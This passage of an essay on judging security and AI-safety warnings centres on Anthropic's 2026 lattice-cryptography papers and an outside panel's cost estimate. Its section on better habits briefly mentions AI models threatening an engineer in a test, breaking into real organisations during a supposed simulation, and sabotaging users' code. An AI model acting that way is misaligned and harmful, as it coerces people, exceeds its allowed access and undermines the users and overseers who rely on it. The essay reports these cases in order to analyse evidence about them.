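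Participants estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another participant who could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and in some of those cases the experimenters told the person being advised about this conflict of interest.

Advisers suggested about $20 on average when their conflict was undisclosed and about $24 when it was disclosed. Listeners who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They made less accurate estimates and earned less than listeners who didn't know about it, while their advisers earned more. Cain and his colleagues suggested that some advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that others may have felt they no longer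 had a duty to be impartial once the listener had been warned.

The same could happen with security warnings. Suppose that after disclosing its interest, the seller starts to warn about 90% of unreal threats instead of 70%. A warning should then raise the estimated probability of a threat from 10% to only about 10.5%. A listener who still assumed the old 70% rate would put it at 13%.

The coin-jar experiment differs from a security market because its advisers were strangers with no reputation to lose and its listeners could not consult anyone else. A company's security manager can compare several vendors and remember which of them misled her last year. The experiment also does not justify hiding a conflict of interest. Readers of the MIT ransomware paper would have had good reason to check its footnotes more carefully if they had known that its lead author sat on Safe Security's advisory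 board. Disclosure is most useful to readers who respond by checking the evidence, which the people guessing at the jars could not do.

Disclosure can also work by discouraging advisers from accepting conflicts of interest. In experiments that Sunita Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who could choose were more likely to turn down a conflict if they would have to disclose it. A university researcher can refuse a seat on a vendor's board, but a security vendor can't avoid its conflict, because the interest that readers need to know about is its whole business.

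## What the cases share and how a safety claim can be made checkable

The people who gave these warnings had very different things to sell, and their claims turned out very differently.

| What was claimed | What was counted | Who could check it | What the speaker sold | What was later found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state could devastate America by computer in fifteen minutes (Clarke and Knake, 2010) | Mostly milder incidents, such as website outages | Nobody without secret clearance, for the worst claims | A book and consulting | No such attack, but Chinese hackers had hidden access to infrastructure networks |
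| Companies lost over $1 trillion in a year (McAfee, 2009) | Guesses by about 1,000 executives, multiplied | Nobody until McAfee explained its method in 2012 | Antivirus software | The survey's own researchers rejected the total |
| Deepfakes rose 31-fold in a year (Onfido, 2023) | Deepfakes in Onfido's own checks, number not given | Only Onfido | Identity checks | A rival found a fourfold rise a year later, and deepfakes in 7% of fraud attempts |
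| AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks (MIT Sloan and Safe Security, 2025) | Every attack by eight groups labelled as AI users | Anyone could check the footnotes, but nobody the attacks | AI software that estimates risk | MIT took the paper offline |
| The first AI-powered ransomware (ESET, 2025) | One program with no victims | Anyone with the same files | Antivirus software | It was a university experiment |
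| AI did 80 to 90% of a spying campaign (Anthropic, 2025) | "Tactical operations", by an unpublished method | Anthropic, and partly the firms it shared data with | The AI model involved | No confirmation of the percentage, but other attackers adopted the method |
| Claude Mythos was too good at hacking to release (Anthropic, 2026) | Software flaws and working exploits | British government testers, partners and some academics | The model and a code scanner | A clear advance in exploiting flaws, an uncertain one in finding them |
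| AI attackers move at machine speed and only AI can stop them (security vendors, 2026) | Time between a hacker's first and second system | Only the vendors | AI defences | AI-assisted attacks rose, but basic measures would have stopped nearly all of them |
| AI could cause human extinction (heads of AI laboratories and many academics, 2023) | Expert opinion | Nobody yet | AI models, in the executives' case | Unresolved |

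What a speaker sold does little to predict how the claim turned out. McAfee and ESET both sold antivirus software, but McAfee's total was worthless, while ESET correctly judged that its discovery was probably a demonstration. The kind of claim is a better guide. Nobody has confirmed the figures of a trillion dollars, 80%, or 80 to 90%, but claims about the direction of events did better. Anthropic predicted that other attackers would copy the method of the 2025 spying campaign, and by its own later account they did. Vendors said that criminals would use AI more, and British and American agencies now agree. Such predictions are also easier to get right, because they don't specify how much or how soon.

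Several figures did not support their headlines because a definition changed between the count and the headline, as with the MIT paper's "AI-driven" ransomware and Anthropic's "tactical operations". Other figures lacked a second number needed to interpret them. The Pentagon's probes were reported without the number of break-ins, Onfido's deepfakes without the number of checks, and the 10,000 flaws found with Mythos without the number of searches. Clarke and Knake withheld their sources, and Anthropic withheld its indicators of compromise. They may have had good reasons, but readers cannot tell whether those reasons were good or merely convenient. The vendors who spoke of machine speed made a threat and a remedy sound like one claim, so evidence of attacks appeared to support their products.

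Outsiders settled claims fastest when the claims were about something they could examine. Others could identify PromptLock's files, and its origin came out within eight days, while McAfee's method stayed secret for three years. Openness may not fully explain the difference, since a speaker with good evidence has more reason to show it.

### The lattice results

In November 2026 Anthropic had another alarming discovery to announce, and this time it gave outsiders nearly everything they needed to judge it.

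Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the older methods that still protect much of the internet. Two of the American standards meant to replace them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare, usually alongside an older method, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

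Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to look for weaknesses in lattice problems. It shared drafts of the results with outside cryptographers and the American government on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). One described a new quantum attack, and the other three supported the security of lattice cryptography, especially of a slower kind that the two standards do not use.

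Anthropic also published the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anyone can run the check without trusting Anthropic or having access to Claude. Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it does not check whether that statement means the same as the English sentence in the paper. Martin reports that only AI models had made that comparison when the papers came out.

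A correct proof also leaves open what an attack would cost in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, addressed that question the same day in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It gave the approximate number of steps in the attack as

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where n is the size of each building block in the lattice, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is a quantity that grows with k. If k stays the same, the number of steps grows much more slowly with n than an exponential such as 2ⁿ would. That was the discovery. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become more secure by increasing k, so the attacker gains little from the slow growth in n.

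The formula could easily mislead someone who put numbers into it. The base-2 logarithm of 256 is 8, so if poly(k) were 1, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, or about 18 billion billion, which would be alarming. CIRG instead calculated, with some help from AI models, how many operations the attack would need against the versions in use. Even for the smallest versions, and on assumptions that favoured the attacker, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far beyond what anyone can run. CIRG therefore concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards.

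Besides reassuring people, CIRG said it expected others to improve the attack soon and that it was unclear whether the improvements would threaten real systems. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could manage, and combine methods that rest on different mathematics. It also wanted standards bodies to approve more alternatives, even if they were less efficient.

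The panel was independent of Anthropic, but its members had interests of their own. CIRG lists their affiliations, mostly universities but also IBM Research, the venture capital firm a16z and Duality Technologies, and notes that they serve in a personal capacity. The list omits that Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design the schemes both standards are based on. A designer might be tempted to play down an attack on his own work, but in this case any rival cryptographer could use the published papers to recalculate how much computation the attack needs.

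On 3 December, NIST, the American agency that issues the standards, wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster (NIST, 2026). Its statement adds less than CIRG's assessment, because NIST was judging standards it had chosen itself and did not explain its reasoning.

Anthropic's own claims were also modest. It said the attack had no practical consequences for today's security but did reduce the company's long-term confidence in the kind of lattice the standards use.

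### Two weeks of rumours

The public heard a very different story before the papers appeared. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that AI laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and predicted that some would break encryption now in use. Two days later he added that the one breakthrough he had specific information about posed no imminent danger to any system in use. Zvi (2026) thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading Aaronson (*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*).

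By then others were claiming that an AI laboratory had broken RSA, and Elon Musk repeated the rumour. On the morning of 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency said that it was reviewing such claims. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) covered this under a headline in which the agency "Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked", although the agency's review did not mean that it endorsed the rumour.

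The exaggeration continued after publication. On 3 December, Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026) opened by referring to "bombshell" revelations that Anthropic's AI had cracked the two standards, though further down it reported CIRG's conclusion that the AI had not.

Anthropic deserves some of the blame. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, criticised the company for letting speculation build for weeks. Over the last weekend, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis shared a link to a CIRG page that announced a forthcoming statement. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) observes that people took the creation of a panel meant to calm such scares as evidence of a catastrophe. In *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, Walsh (2026) complains that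 security staff had to drop other work to answer questions about the scare.

A short statement that the papers did not concern RSA would have helped. But Anthropic may have found it hard to reassure people further, because it reportedly knew of a different weakness that did affect encryption in use. American officials revealed that such discoveries existed on 2 December, the day after Walsh called the scare a stunt. His criticism of the publicity was reasonable, but readers who concluded that the laboratories had found nothing to worry about were wrong.

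### Why mathematics is easier to check

Most claims about AI safety cannot be checked the way the lattice results were. A proof stays the same, and a computer can test every step of it. A claim that an AI model deceives its users describes behaviour that may change with the wording of a request or the next version of the model. An outsider repeating the test needs the same model and the same instructions, and may still get a different result.

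Cryptographers had also agreed on what they were measuring. They call a system broken if an attack takes less computation than the system's designers promised, even if the attack is still impractical. AI researchers have no comparable definition of a "misaligned" or "autonomous" model. Even "broken" can be misunderstood. When Bruce Schneier wrote that December that a source had told him a widely used elliptic curve was broken, he had to add that cryptographers and the public mean different things by the word.

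The lattice attack was also safe to publish because nobody could use it, whereas a working method for getting a model to help make a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish in full. Cryptography also has many experts outside the AI companies who have spent their careers attacking one another's systems, but few outsiders can study those companies' most advanced models closely. So only the less mathematical parts of the episode can be copied. Anthropic said exactly which systems the result concerned, showed it to critics before publication and did not overstate how practical it was.

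### Better habits and their costs

A report about what an AI system did should say whether it happened in a test or in ordinary use. If a model threatened an engineer, for example, the report should say whether the engineer was real. This disclosure gets developers less attention, because a laboratory result makes a duller headline. Readers may also dismiss a danger that has appeared only in tests, although tests are the best place to discover it. The distinction between tests and ordinary use is not always clear. Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations during what it had told them was a simulation.

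Denominators matter as much for alignment as for cybercrime. Suppose a model sabotages its user's code once in every 1,000 tasks. A team that gives it 3,000 tasks has a

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of seeing this at least once. The team could then truthfully announce that the model sabotages code, but it would almost certainly have made the same announcement about a model that did so ten times as often. "Three times in 3,000 tasks" is far more informative, and it isn't necessarily reassuring. If customers give the model a million such tasks a day, it will sabotage about 1,000 of them. The same arithmetic limits claims of safety. A team that sees no sabotage in 3,000 tasks can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,000.

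CIRG urged AI laboratories to report every attack they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each attempt had taken. An unsuccessful attack is good evidence that a system is secure only if the attacker tried hard. But a laboratory that publishes this information shows competitors how it uses its computing power, and may show criminals which systems are not worth attacking.

People who make a prediction should state what would prove it wrong, and by when. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft tracker by a newsletter on information warfare, did something similar for the RSA rumour by defining four ratings in advance. A rumour alone rates "low", a published but unchecked method "mixed", a method that outside cryptographers have checked "credible", and a repeatable break of full-sized keys "confirmed". Readers could see what evidence would change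 the rating. However, a tracker that relies on public evidence would also give a low rating to a real break that a laboratory was keeping secret. Deadlines can mislead too, since someone who is right about a danger but wrong by a year will appear to have raised a false alarm.

A company should present the threat and the remedy as separate claims, each with its own evidence, even though this means giving up an effective sales pitch. It should still include a remedy, because fear works better when people also hear that something can be done. One solution is to recommend a remedy that the speaker does not sell, as CIRG did when it told organisations to keep adopting public standards that many suppliers offer.

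Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy, but it can backfire. Advisers in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated more after disclosing one. A disclosure should therefore accompany evidence that readers can check. It should also cover reputational as well as financial interests, so that readers of a panel's report know if a member is judging his own design.

Corrections should appear where the error did and say what was wrong. When the American warning came out on 2 December, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told his followers on X, "Do not ignore this". He advised them to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, writes that Prince then walked this back and told people to follow the official guidelines, but that "breathless" newspaper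 stories followed anyway. A correction in a separate post does little for someone who has seen only the first. Soghoian (2026) handled changes better in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, listing at the top what he had added and on which day. However, a writer who marks every change can look less reliable than one who never admits a mistake.

Giving outsiders access is the most useful of these habits, but it also has the greatest drawbacks. It takes up staff time, increases the risk of leaks, and gives the developer a new kind of power over the people who check its work.

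### When the evidence has to stay secret

The strongest objection to this openness is that replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and a published attack could be used against everyone who had not finished. Two days after the lattice papers, three American agencies announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the systems or describe the discoveries.

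Outsiders tried to guess the weakness despite the silence. On the day of the announcement, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the National Security Agency's (NSA) new guidance with its earlier advice. He concluded that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, but that RSA might be safe for a while (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda, 2026). Five days later, the *New York Times* reported that the weakness was indeed in elliptic-curve cryptography. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Anthropic had known since at least October and that OpenAI reproduced the discovery in November.

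If that account is right, a capable attacker could have drawn the same conclusion as Valsorda, while most of the public had only Prince's broader warning about RSA. Another laboratory had also reproduced the result within weeks. Keeping the method secret still gave defenders time, but keeping the affected systems secret probably gave them less, and it made it harder for organisations to decide what to replace first.

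A company that has to keep a method secret can still commit to its claim by publishing a hash of the details, as Anthropic did for its Mythos findings, along with a fixed date for releasing them. It can also let outside experts study the evidence in confidence and say publicly whether it supports the warning. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and allow them to talk.

### Who lets the evaluators in

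Outside experts can only do this if they have access, and developers decide who gets it, when, and to which version of a model. With Mythos, British government testers began with a weaker version than Anthropic's partners had, and curl's lead developer never got the access he was offered. Even for the lattice papers, Anthropic chose which cryptographers saw the drafts.

An evaluator who expects to need access again has a reason to soften criticism. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the unpublished cryptographic discoveries are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they speak. Governments can create the same dependence. He cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the laboratories' AI research on cryptography and had proposed security clearances and a "first look" at the findings for any work that continued.

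Publication solved this problem for the lattice results, because after 30 November nobody needed Anthropic's permission to examine them. Where full publication is impossible, evaluators could insist, before they begin, on the right to publish unwelcome results without the developer's approval. They could also state in their report which version they tested, for how long, and who paid. Such terms may lead developers to admit fewer evaluators, but the public could at least learn about a refusal.

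### Waiting for proof

Checking a warning takes time, which can make a true warning come too late. But checking can be quick, and a warning is sometimes useful before the checking is finished. In June 2026 Anthropic privately told the designers of HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, that Claude had found an attack on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) made the attack public on 28 July and said that it affected no system in use. HAWK had been open to examination since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. According to Qtonic Quantum's newsletter, HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours after the announcement, but its designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics. The warning was correct, and the delay harmed nobody because nobody depended on HAWK.

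Waiting is riskier when people are already exposed. In the opening example, outside confirmation raised the chance that a seller's warning was right from about 13% to 73%. Suppose a precaution costs $20,000 and fully prevents the loss if the threat is real. Before confirmation, it is worth buying only if the loss would exceed about $150,000 ($20,000 ÷ 0.13). After confirmation, that threshold falls to about $27,000. People who could lose millions should therefore act before the check is complete, while most others can wait.

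An early warning can be honest about how little its author knows. In early November, for example, Britain's cybersecurity chief warned of a "real prospect" of a rise in attacks, three weeks before his agency reported one. People could have checked more of his warning if he had said how large a rise he expected.

### A headline, rewritten

On 30 November CBS News published an Associated Press story as *Anthropic says unreleased Claude models found theoretical way to crack internet encryption*. The word "theoretical" is accurate, and the story itself said that nobody could currently use the findings in a practical attack. But a reader who saw only the headline could not tell which encryption it meant, what kind of computer the attack needed, or whether the new method was any better than the old ones. A checkable version is longer:

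"Anthropic has published a quantum attack on the cryptographic standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An outside panel estimates that the attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, far more than known attacks."

Anyone who finds a cheap enough version of the attack can prove that sentence out of date.
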